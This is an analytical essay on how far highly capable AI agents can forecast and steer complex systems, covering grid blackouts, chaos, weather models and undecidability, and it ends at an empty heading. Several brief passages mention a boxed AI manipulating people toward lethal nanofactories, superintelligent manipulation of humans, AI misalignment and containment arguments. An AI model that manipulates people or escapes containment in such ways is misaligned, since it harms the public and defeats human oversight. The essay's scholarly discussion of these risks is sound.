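# How far highly capable agents can predict and control complex systems

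## What the question is and the concepts it needs

A highly capable agent is a system that outperforms the best human experts at most tasks of planning, science and engineering, whether or not anyone has built one yet. Some accounts of very advanced AI assume that such an agent would rarely make a serious mistake. To see what that assumption involves, suppose a country puts one in charge of its power grid. If the agent forecasts demand and schedules power stations better than any human engineer, and spots faults sooner, what could still go wrong?

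(Nobody runs a grid this way today. Human operators in control rooms do the job with the help of monitoring software, as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes. Utilities do use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to service first, but Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven outputs, and outputs nobody can audit, hold back wider use.)

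The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal illustrates the difficulty. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, traces it to many interacting factors. Operators had damped a series of oscillations on the grid earlier that day, but their measures also raised the voltage. Spain's operators had to switch shunt reactors, which lower voltage, by hand. At 12:32 they had about 58% of that capacity connected and no time to connect the rest. Generators then began disconnecting automatically because the voltage was too high, which raised it further. The first large loss came at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. The automatic defence plan, which cuts off some customers to save the rest, could not stop an overvoltage collapse. Portugal needed 12 hours to restore power and Spain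 16, according to the trade site Digital Substation.

A more capable operator would have fixed part of this easily, since machines are good at switching reactors within seconds. Other parts seem to depend less on skill. Many generators had protection settings (the thresholds at which they disconnect) that differed from the requirements or from what the grid needed, and greater skill in the control room does little to reveal settings that nobody has reported. There was also no earlier overvoltage blackout in Europe to learn from.

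### Error and intention

An agent could also black out a country on purpose. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, keep the cases apart. They speak of *misalignment* when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and of a *mistake* when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to that harm. Their example of a mistake happens to be a grid: an agent does not realise that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it, burns it out and causes an outage. (They have separate headings for misuse, where a user asks for the harm, and for structural risks, where many parties interact badly and no single one is at fault.)

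The question here is about *catastrophic errors*, which are actions that cause very large, hard-to-reverse harm that the agent itself did not intend. The Iberian blackout probably wasn't severe enough to qualify, because the power came back within a day. A blackout that burned out large transformers across a whole country would be, because they can take years to replace.

The definition includes gambles that looked sensible when the agent made them and then lost, so a catastrophic error need not be a stupid one. The line between error and intention is also not sharp. Shah and colleagues use "know" so broadly that it includes an "instinctive" bias a model picked up in training, and their scheme therefore counts some of what an outsider would call honest error as misalignment.

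### State, model, prediction, control and feedback

A power grid is a *complex system*: it has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to infer from the parts taken singly. The *state* of a system is everything about it, at one moment, that bears on what it does next. For a grid that means the voltage at every junction, the speed of every generator, the position of every switch, the threshold of every protective relay and a great deal else. Engineers write the state at time t as x(t) and describe the system's behaviour with a rule:

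x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here u(t) is what the operator does, and w(t) is every outside influence on the system that the operator doesn't choose, such as lightning, clouds over solar farms and millions of people deciding when to cook. The operator never sees x(t) itself, only slightly inaccurate measurements y(t) of parts of it.

A *model* is the operator's representation of f. It might be a set of equations, a simulator or what a neural network has learned in training. *Model error* is the difference between how the model represents the system and how the system behaves.

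*Prediction* means using the model and the latest measurements to make claims about later states. A prediction can be exact ("this substation will be at 418 kilovolts at noon on the 28th") or statistical ("it will go over 420 kilovolts on about three days this year"). Statistical predictions are often possible even when exact ones are not.

*Control* means choosing u(t) so that the state stays where the operator wants it. In *feedback control*, the operator repeatedly measures the system and corrects deviations from the target, so u(t) depends on the latest y(t) and not just on a plan made beforehand. For example, European grids aim for a frequency of 50 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow slightly and the frequency drops. Governors at the power stations detect the drop and add power, without needing to predict which customers will use more electricity.

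Control can succeed where detailed prediction fails, so showing that nobody can predict a system does not show that nobody can control it. Prediction can also succeed without control. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them.

### Uncertainty that knowledge removes, and uncertainty that it does not

The grid agent may not know that a particular line needs maintenance, but it could find out from an inspection. It also won't know exactly where the clouds will be over Andalusia at noon three weeks from now, and no inspection would change that. Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* when more knowledge would remove it and *aleatory* when it would not.

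In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew, for one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing. Nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, say this picture is one source of the belief that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power, and they object that no agent can have the data Laplace imagined. Instruments have finite precision, and theories have passed tests only under certain conditions. Computers round off numbers, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise at the smallest scales. Better instruments and bigger computers reduce some of this uncertainty, but quantum physics sets a minimum that no agent can get below.

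The floor on uncertainty usually doesn't matter, because an approximate answer is good enough for tasks such as building a bridge. It matters under *chaos*, where a system follows fixed rules but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The uncertainty that can't be removed then eventually grows large enough to affect predictions of things people care about.

Much uncertainty could be removed in principle, but only by doing things nobody wants to do. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that in October 2026 the regulator warned that Spain's process for restoring power after a blackout has never been fully tested. The obvious way to test it fully is to cut power to the whole country. Without a test, an agent could think about the restart procedure indefinitely and still not know whether a particular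 backup generator will start.

### Headroom

Greater capability helps more with some tasks than with others. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses *headroom* to mean the gap between human ability at a task and the best ability possible. The group explains the idea with three games.

Tic-tac-toe has practically no headroom. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, and a superintelligence could do no better.

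Chess has a lot. The best program has beaten the best human since 1997, and Shah and colleagues put the top engine's rating at 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. By the usual formula that gap gives the engine an expected score of 98.8% against the strongest human player in history. (The two ratings come from separate pools of players, so the percentage is rough.)

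Humans are bad at predicting where a pinball will go, and more capable agents would be too. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that, on an idealised table, a ball bouncing among three discs becomes unpredictable within 12 bounces even if the player knows its starting position to the width of an atom. The headroom for improving on human predictions is small because the ceiling on how well any agent can predict the ball is low.

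Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and then send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, which keeps it out of the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic. AI Impacts acknowledges that a machine might also win by reacting faster. So although the ceiling on forecasting the ball's path is low, there can be plenty of headroom for other tasks on the same table, such as keeping the ball in play for an hour. Similarly, grid operators routinely keep the voltage at a substation within limits for a month, even though it may be impossible for anyone to forecast the exact voltage there a month ahead.

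It is unclear how many of the tasks people care about resemble forecasting pinball. AI Impacts offers its page as a starting point for discussion, with several reservations. Many important systems have so many variables that it is hard to prove whether or when they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes design the chaos out of a system, make it irrelevant, or choose which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. On this view, fewer systems are truly unpredictable than are chaotic.

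### The limits on any superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as, at minimum, a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They write that even this system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of limit.

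| Limit | What Genewein and colleagues include |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal outruns light. Erasing information costs a minimum of energy (Landauer's principle). Physics also caps the speed of computation (Bremermann's limit) and the information that a finite space with finite energy can hold (the Bekenstein bound). |
| Real time | The world runs at its own pace. Where no simulation is precise enough, as with the weather, organisms, economies or societies, an experiment takes as long as it takes. Large simulations take time too. |
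| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but not achievable with finite space and energy. Making the achievable ones takes time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which limits what an agent can predict and steer. |
| Complexity theory | Solving some kinds of problem may take impractical amounts of computation. Many of these bounds describe the worst case, and approximate solutions often do far better in practice. |
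| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorem (any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided) and the halting problem (no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop). |

These limits affect the grid agent very unequally. Light covers a thousand kilometres in about three milliseconds, and the Iberian cascade took about 24 seconds from the first large loss of generation to the loss of the lines abroad, so the speed of light was hardly the obstacle. Scheduling power stations is computationally hard, but grid operators solve it well enough every day. Missing knowledge and the need to wait for events in real time look like more serious limits. To learn how an ageing relay behaves in a once-in-a-decade storm, the agent has to wait for the storm or have a simulation that already models the relay correctly.

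Genewein and colleagues caution in the table's caption that the limits do not readily show whether an ASI could do something concrete, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. This seems correct, and it makes the list much less useful than a reader might hope. The physical bounds are far above what ordinary tasks require. Results in complexity theory cover whole classes of problems, while an agent usually needs only a rough solution to one instance. The entry on ignorance probably matters most for accidents, but it is not quantified. Determining whether a particular agent will black out Spain would require studying the Spanish grid, in addition to knowing these general limits.

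The same report describes an ideal learner, called AIXI, that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world and updates on each observation. No computer can run it, but it serves as the theoretical upper limit of intelligence. Its method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes possible on average across all computable worlds. It still makes some, because it starts out ignorant and has to learn, and the damage they do depends on what it controls at the time.

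### Two opposite uses of the same limits

Some people conclude from such limits that AI will be less powerful than others fear. AI Impacts has in mind a story told by word of mouth, in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in lethal nanofactories. Chaos makes that plan absurd, because no intelligence could forecast the chain. Heninger and Johnson make a milder claim of the same type, that if parts of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence will find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

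According to AI Impacts, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that intelligence matters less as goals become more distant. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, and concluded that humans using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because a trade-off between intelligence and other traits, such as charisma, would also explain the Swedish data, and because the argument suggests only that the gap in skill is smaller than expected, not that it is close to zero.

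Other people expect the same limits to cause accidents. In their view, an agent that acts in systems it cannot fully predict will sooner or later do great harm that it did not foresee. Shah and colleagues say the main cause of mistakes is the complexity of the real world, though they think mistakes are significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment.

Limits on prediction and control do not by themselves make an agent less powerful or accident-prone. They make it less powerful only where the feared ability depends on a forecast that nobody can make. They make it accident-prone only where it acts despite the missing forecast and feedback fails to catch the error in time. Both can be true of the same agent. It might be unable to script a chain of conversations ending in nanofactories and still be able to black out a country by mistake, because wrecking a grid takes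 much less foresight than steering a society. Whether the limits make an agent accident-prone depends largely on its *exposure*, the number and stakes of the actions in which its error could cause great harm. An agent that drafts maintenance schedules for engineers to check has little exposure, while one that operates every breaker in the country has a great deal.

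## Chaos and how far ahead a system can be forecast

An agent running Spain's power grid would want to forecast cloud cover, because clouds reduce the output of solar farms. It could do this well for tomorrow, less well for next week, and hardly at all for a particular noon three weeks away. In a chaotic system, how much further ahead a better forecaster could predict depends mostly on how fast small errors grow.

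### The prediction horizon

Suppose the forecaster's picture of the system is wrong at the start by a small amount δ. In a chaotic system the error grows by roughly the same factor in each unit of time, so after a time t it is about

error(t) ≈ δ e^(λt)

Here λ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the *Lyapunov exponent*. (Strictly, it is the average growth rate of an infinitely small error over an infinitely long time.) Let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ, so Δ = δ e^(λT), and solving for T gives

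T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ roughly equals the error of a guess from long-run statistics, then T is the *prediction horizon*, after which a forecast of the exact state is no better than such a guess. A forecaster who needs more accuracy sets a lower Δ and gets a shorter T.

Because T grows with the logarithm of precision, even large improvements in measurement extend it only a little. If a system's errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, and instruments ten times as precise extend T by 3.3 days. A thousandfold improvement extends it by ten days and a millionfold improvement by twenty.

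The growth rate matters much more, and it varies enormously. AI Impacts estimates that the Lyapunov time (1/λ) is under a second for chaos in neurons and probably over 100,000 years for the slow convection in the Earth's mantle. So the mantle may well be chaotic, but its chaos would be too slow to affect whether people can predict earthquakes. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring conditions inside a fault.

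The formula also overstates how far ahead a forecaster can predict, because it assumes that the only error is in the starting state. An imperfect model of the system adds new errors at every step.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger's idealised pinball table shows where a growth rate comes from. A ball bounces among three discs of radius R = 2 cm, with a gap of L = 5 cm between neighbouring discs.

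A ball whose path runs a distance b to the side of a disc's centre hits the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db further over, hits at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave with an angle of 2dθ between their paths. The next disc is at least L = 5 cm away, so the balls are at least 2L dθ apart when they reach it. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the gap between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

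λ is ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce. An error of one micrometre has to grow 10,000-fold to reach a centimetre, which takes ln(10,000)/ln 5, or about 5.7 bounces. An error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) has to grow 100-million-fold, which takes about 11.4 bounces. By the twelfth bounce this error is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disc, and the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Improving the precision from a micrometre to the width of an atom therefore extends the forecast by fewer than six bounces.

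Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how much a cleverer agent could gain by measuring the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom. Measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain, and the error in velocity then grows in the same way. Heninger also analyzes the quantum version and finds that the ball's wave packet spreads at the same rate as the classical error grows.

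Predictions could improve somewhat before reaching that limit. To predict eight bounces to within a centimetre, a player would need to know the starting position to within about 26 nanometres, and Heninger grants that a superintelligence might manage this with better cameras and more precisely machined boards. But the calculation leaves out errors in velocity and uses the smallest possible growth factor, so the true limit is probably under 12 bounces.

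### When better measurements stop helping

In the pinball example, quantum physics sets the hard limit on how far ahead one can forecast. The formula itself allows any horizon if the forecaster can make δ small enough. But in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that for some fluids, two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error."

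The reason is that a fluid contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change faster. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) recounts Lorenz's illustration, in which errors in the position of a 1,000-kilometre cyclone double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Errors in the eddies spoil the forecast of the clouds, which then spoils the forecast of the cyclone.

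Palmer illustrates this with a numerical example. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. In the example, observations are perfect and a model forecasts cyclones well for 7 days. Halving the width of the boxes requires a more powerful computer and lets the model represent smaller motions. If errors in these motions grow twice as fast as errors in the larger ones, the halving adds 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. Infinitely many halvings would give 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days, so an infinitely powerful computer would only double the range.

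Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, derive a similar sum from the standard theory of turbulence. An error in eddies of one size spreads to the next size up in about the time the smaller eddies take to turn over, which is proportional to their size to the power ⅔. If the eddies at each level are half the size of those at the level above, each level adds 0.63 times as much time as the one above, for a total of about 2.7 turnover times of the largest eddies. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) reports the same kind of series in a simplified model whose copies differed only in thermal noise.

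This claim is stronger than saying the system is chaotic. In ordinary chaos the growth rate λ is fixed, and a smaller initial error always extends the forecast, if only a little. In Lorenz's fluid a smaller error grows faster, which cancels most of the benefit. *Beyond chaos* (2025) points out that λ would have to be infinite for a vanishingly small error to matter within a fixed time.

Real air has a finite λ, because viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, and below that size the ordinary formula applies again, but this doesn't help a forecaster. Valadão and colleagues estimate that extending the horizon this way by one turnover time of the largest eddies would require shrinking the error by a factor of about e^√Re, where Re (the Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent a flow is) is around a billion for ordinary wind. That factor is a 1 followed by more than 13,000 zeros. The random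 jostling of molecules creates errors far larger than such a forecast could tolerate, and *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) finds, again in a simplified model, that the jostling affects the largest motions within a few turnover times.

(An actual butterfly is probably harmless. The writers of a letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* conclude that friction between molecules damps out so small a disturbance before it can cause a tornado. In Valadão and colleagues' simulations, such a disturbance does eventually grow if the equations are exactly deterministic, but it first shrinks so much that it can disappear into the thermal noise.)

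It is uncertain how well these results apply to the real atmosphere. Lorenz's model gave forecast ranges of about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. But it modeled a two-dimensional fluid, and according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that Lorenz combined two-dimensional equations with an energy spectrum that doesn't belong to them. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern three-dimensional fluids, have a finite forecast horizon, and he linked the question to the Millennium Prize problem about whether their solutions stay smooth. A proof that solutions can break down under a smooth outside force is one accepted way to settle the prize problem, but it would not by itself show how errors grow in ordinary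 weather.

Simulations provide better evidence. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) concludes from idealised simulators and operational forecasts that the effect exists for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scale at which viscosity dominates. It adds that the effect is intermittent, so forecasters can often tell in advance when it will be severe. Experiments with detailed physics-based models put the forecasting limit at 15 to 17 days for the middle latitudes and over 20 days for the tropics.

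### Good starting states, found afterwards

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, report a result that seems to contradict all this. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and looked for starting states that would make GraphCast's forecasts accurate.

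For each starting time, they ran GraphCast forward from the ERA5 state and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this about 400 times for each starting time, first matching two days of weather and then lengthening the window by three days at a time, up to 14 days.

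At ten days, the fitted forecasts had 86% less error than forecasts from the original ERA5 states. Error fell by between 77% and 91% for all 732 starting times, and the changes to the original states were no bigger than the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim used higher numerical precision and fitted 32 days of weather. Those forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern kept a statistically significant advantage until day 33 and met the usual standard for practical usefulness until day 27.5.

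This shows that good starting states exist, but not that anyone could have found them in advance, because the fitting used the weather of the following weeks, which a forecaster doesn't have. Hindsight helps in the same way with the pinball table. Each bounce magnifies small differences in where the ball started, which makes its path hard to forecast. But because of that magnification, someone with a recording of the whole path could work out the starting position much more precisely than any camera could have measured it at the time.

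On average, Vonich and Hakim's changes to the starting states strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Separate evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. Forecasters could apply the average change every day as a standard correction, but when Vonich and Hakim added it to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%. Almost all of the benefit came from corrections specific to one date, and Vonich and Hakim say that finding the corrected starting states in real time is an open problem.

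It is also unclear how much of the gain came from a better picture of the atmosphere. A fitted starting state can also contain errors that happen to cancel GraphCast's own. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the fitted states to a second network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. At four days they cut its error by 21%, against 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. The comparison is a little unfair to the fitted states, since Pangu-Weather takes in one snapshot of the atmosphere where GraphCast takes two, and it ignores vertical winds. Still, a large part of the improvement seems to be specific to GraphCast. (*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) takes up the problem of separating the two kinds of error, with the same version of GraphCast.)

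The starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, so the result isn't mere curve-fitting, and GraphCast must have learned a good deal about how the atmosphere moves. Vonich and Hakim think the simplest explanation is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns really are predictable for a month or more, and that small-scale errors affect them only weakly. But the version of GraphCast they used has a grid of one degree, or about 110 km at the equator, which is too coarse to represent thunderstorms, the supposed source of the fast-growing errors.

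### Weather models without butterflies

GraphCast, an AI weather model, is chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim started it from slightly different states, the differences doubled about once a day. But neither GraphCast nor other AI weather models show the effect Lorenz described in 1969, where smaller errors grow faster. Palmer describes a 2023 test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig shrank the usual initial errors a thousandfold. The tiny errors then grew very quickly in physics-based models but not in Pangu-Weather. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models built to produce a spread of possible forecasts, using a single starting date. These models also struggled to reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale errors.

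*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data. ERA5 leaves out small, fast motions, and most AI models learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. A network trained on such data can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on cyclones without representing any thunderstorms, so it avoids the errors that come with them.

To test the idea, they used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks that were identical except for how much of this system they were given. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and had no butterfly effect. In their version of the system, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the toy atmosphere itself. Networks given everything reproduced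 the rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

They then looked at Pangu-Weather, which comes as four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network, where small errors grew much faster, more like they do in physics-based models.

That drop probably has more than one cause. A ten-day forecast takes 10 steps with the first network and 240 with the last, and every step adds some model error. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, had already found that predicting a distant day in one big step works better than in many small ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also don't claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect. It generates more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and its errors don't always grow fastest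 where it rains, whereas errors in physics-based models do. The toy atmosphere is better evidence for their explanation, because there they could vary the training data and hold everything else fixed.

They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. One of these estimated past weather usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching network that ran forwards. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and when physicists run their own equations backwards, the values grow without limit. A network that runs backwards smoothly has therefore learned a system with smoother dynamics than the real atmosphere.

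So AI weather models are poor instruments for measuring how predictable the weather is. Even if small-scale errors do limit forecasts to two or three weeks, a model with no small scales would show a longer horizon, because it lacks the cause of the limit. Vonich and Hakim's case is somewhat stronger, because they compared their forecasts with real weather rather than with a second run of the same model. But they had to use the real weather to find the starting states, so their results don't show how well an agent could have done without it. The horizon for large-scale patterns could be longer than two weeks, but proving that will require forecasts made before the weather happens.

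The absence of a realistic butterfly effect in AI weather models mostly helps forecasters, since a model that ignores fast motions predicts slow ones better. But other studies have found these models weak at forecasting extremes with no precedent in their training data, which would matter more to a grid operator than slightly worse forecasts of ordinary weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues wonder whether the missing small scales are part of the reason for this weakness.

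### Whether chaos caps intelligence

Heninger and Johnson generalize from results like the pinball calculation. They argue that because no agent can measure the present perfectly, every chaotic system has a time beyond which no agent can predict specifically what will happen. If a plan needs a prediction past that time, extra intelligence helps little, and a superintelligence faces the same limit as everyone else. They think this applies to weather and probably to some aspects of human behaviour.

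The premises are mostly sound, but people dispute how much follows from them. Many reply that the argument proves too much, because replacing "a superintelligence" with "humans" seems to show that humans can't plan in a world full of chaotic systems either. Yet humans reached the Moon by finding predictable parts of the world and building on them. To show that a superintelligence couldn't go much further, someone would have to show that humans have already found most of the predictable parts, and nobody has. Any such argument would also have to account for the progress humans are still making.

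Even if other systems contain undiscovered order, the limits on forecasting specific chaotic systems remain. Nobody will forecast the thirtieth bounce of a pinball, for example. Heninger and Johnson agree that there are many tasks at which AI could do much better than humans. One commenter thinks their essay conflates two questions, since an AI that did the work of 10 trillion smart, conscientious people at a hundred times human speed would leave humanity far behind without being omniscient.

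An agent can also work around the ceiling by forecasting statistics, which often remain predictable after the exact state no longer is. Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and count how many contain, say, a flood. According to Palmer, relief agencies used to wait for the disaster, but now they send food and medicine when the forecast probability passes a level chosen in advance. ECMWF, the European weather centre, has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and reports skill well beyond two weeks for suitably chosen quantities. Similarly, our grid agent can learn how often noon is cloudy in late April and keep enough gas plants ready, even though it can't know whether noon on the 28th will be cloudy.

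Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems but add two exceptions. The statistics may drift unpredictably, or the system may have several patterns of behaviour and settle into one or another depending on how it started. An agent that had learned the statistics of one pattern could be badly wrong about another. This matters for catastrophic errors because the agent would have had good reason to be confident, based on its past record.

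An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable parts of a system. Professional pinball players do this when they keep the ball away from the discs, and a reader of Heninger's essay remarked that control usually means avoiding situations that take a genius to survive. A very capable AI asked for a plan would presumably offer one that works regardless of the weather. Chaos makes such plans require more resources, because they need reserves and fallbacks, and sometimes no such plan exists. An agent can also misjudge which parts are unpredictable. If it thinks it can forecast ten days ahead when it can forecast only two, it will make plans that are less robust than they look.

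### Steering by small corrections

The last reply is that a chaotic system's sensitivity to tiny disturbances also makes it possible to steer the system with tiny, well-placed pushes. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for doing this in 1990, and it works even though nobody can forecast the system for long.

The method relies on the many steady states and repeating cycles that a chaotic system contains. The system would stay in any of these forever if it were placed there exactly, but it leaves if it is even slightly off. Left alone, it keeps passing near them. The controller waits for the system to come close to the target state or cycle, then makes a small adjustment to hold it there.

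One example is a toy model of an insect population. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum, next year's fraction is r·x·(1 − x), where r measures how fast the insects breed. With r = 3.9, the population varies chaotically. It would stay the same each year at x* = 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.744, but a small gap between x and x* is multiplied by about −1.9 every year, so the population never settles there.

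Now suppose a keeper can change r slightly, perhaps through the food supply. Near x*, raising r by a small amount raises next year's population by about 0.19 times that amount. To cancel the growth of the gap, the keeper should change r by 1.9/0.19, or 10, times the gap. If the population comes within 0.005 of x* from above, the keeper raises r by 0.05, or little more than 1%. The next year's gap is then about 0.0002, instead of almost 0.01 without the correction. The keeper then measures again and makes a much smaller correction, and the population stays near x* as long as the keeper continues.

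The keeper needs to know the rule near x* and to measure the population each year. There is no need to forecast the population decades ahead. But the horizon formula hasn't gone away. If the keeper can measure the population to within 0.0001 and can correct gaps of up to 0.005, then λ near x* is ln 1.9, or 0.64 per year, and T = ln(50)/0.64, which is about six years. A keeper who goes away for longer than that will probably come back to find the insects jumping about again, and will have to wait for them to wander close to x* once more. (Delays and weak controls limit feedback of every kind, chaotic or not.)

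Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson argues that, with precise enough measurements and models, an agent could use even a very weak influence to control a chaotic system as far ahead as it likes. This seems right in principle for ordinary chaos. But the effect of a push and the error in the agent's measurements grow at the same rate. If the push is smaller than the measurement error, it will change the weather two weeks later, but the agent can't tell in which direction. To steer the weather with a push as small as a butterfly's wingbeat, the agent would need to know what the air is doing at that scale everywhere that matters. If Lorenz was right about fluids, even this wouldn't let it steer the weather more than a few weeks ahead.

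AI Impacts takes the more modest view that people can already partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainty builds up. Other agents may also be working against them. A commenter points out that a simpler controller that measures and corrects more often can cancel the influence of a cleverer one that acts rarely.

Sometimes it is easier to stop the system from being chaotic. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) swings chaotically, but if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, it will stand upright, which makes it trivial to predict. The pendulum stands only while the motor runs. Similarly, an agent that uses constant small corrections to hold a city's power supply or a region's rainfall in an unnatural state can do so only until it loses contact with the system.

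## What computation cannot settle about a system's future

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody can measure the present exactly. A computer program's code and input can be known exactly, and every step follows from the one before. Yet mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about what programs will eventually do. Genewein and colleagues list this result among the limits on any superintelligence, and several writers on AI safety have built arguments on it. Most of these arguments are weaker than the theorems themselves, because they rely on conditions that real machines and tasks don't meet.

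### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

Suppose the grid agent writes a program to schedule power stations, and the engineers want to know whether the program will ever finish. Running it will tell them if it does finish, but if it is still going after a week, it might need one more day or be stuck in a loop forever.

The engineers would like a *halting checker*, a program that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether that program would stop on that input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that nobody can write one. The proof goes as follows:

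1. Suppose somebody has written a halting checker, H.
2. Use H to build another program, D, whose input is the code of some program P. D begins by running H to find out whether P would stop if P received its own code as input.
3. If H reports that P would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P would run forever, D stops.
4. Now run D on its own code. If H reports that D will stop, D runs forever. If H reports that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it was not a halting checker after all.

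In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost any question about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. No method can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind. Undecidable questions include whether a program ever prints a zero and whether two programs always give the same output.

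Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is entirely predictable.

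Proving whether even a small program ever stops can be very hard. A *busy beaver* is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple machines with a given number of internal states. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues noted in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that nobody had identified the five-state busy beaver for certain, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, which included separate proofs for a few of the machines. It confirmed the existing record holder, which stops after 47,176,870 steps.

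The theorems also assume unlimited memory and time. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever. A checker could in principle wait for the program to stop or repeat a state, but this is hopeless in practice, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The engineers probably need to know only whether the schedule will be ready by six o'clock, not whether the scheduling program will ever stop. They can check whether it meets that deadline by running it until six. For finite machines and tasks with deadlines, the obstacle is the time and memory needed to compute the answer.

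### Processes without shortcuts

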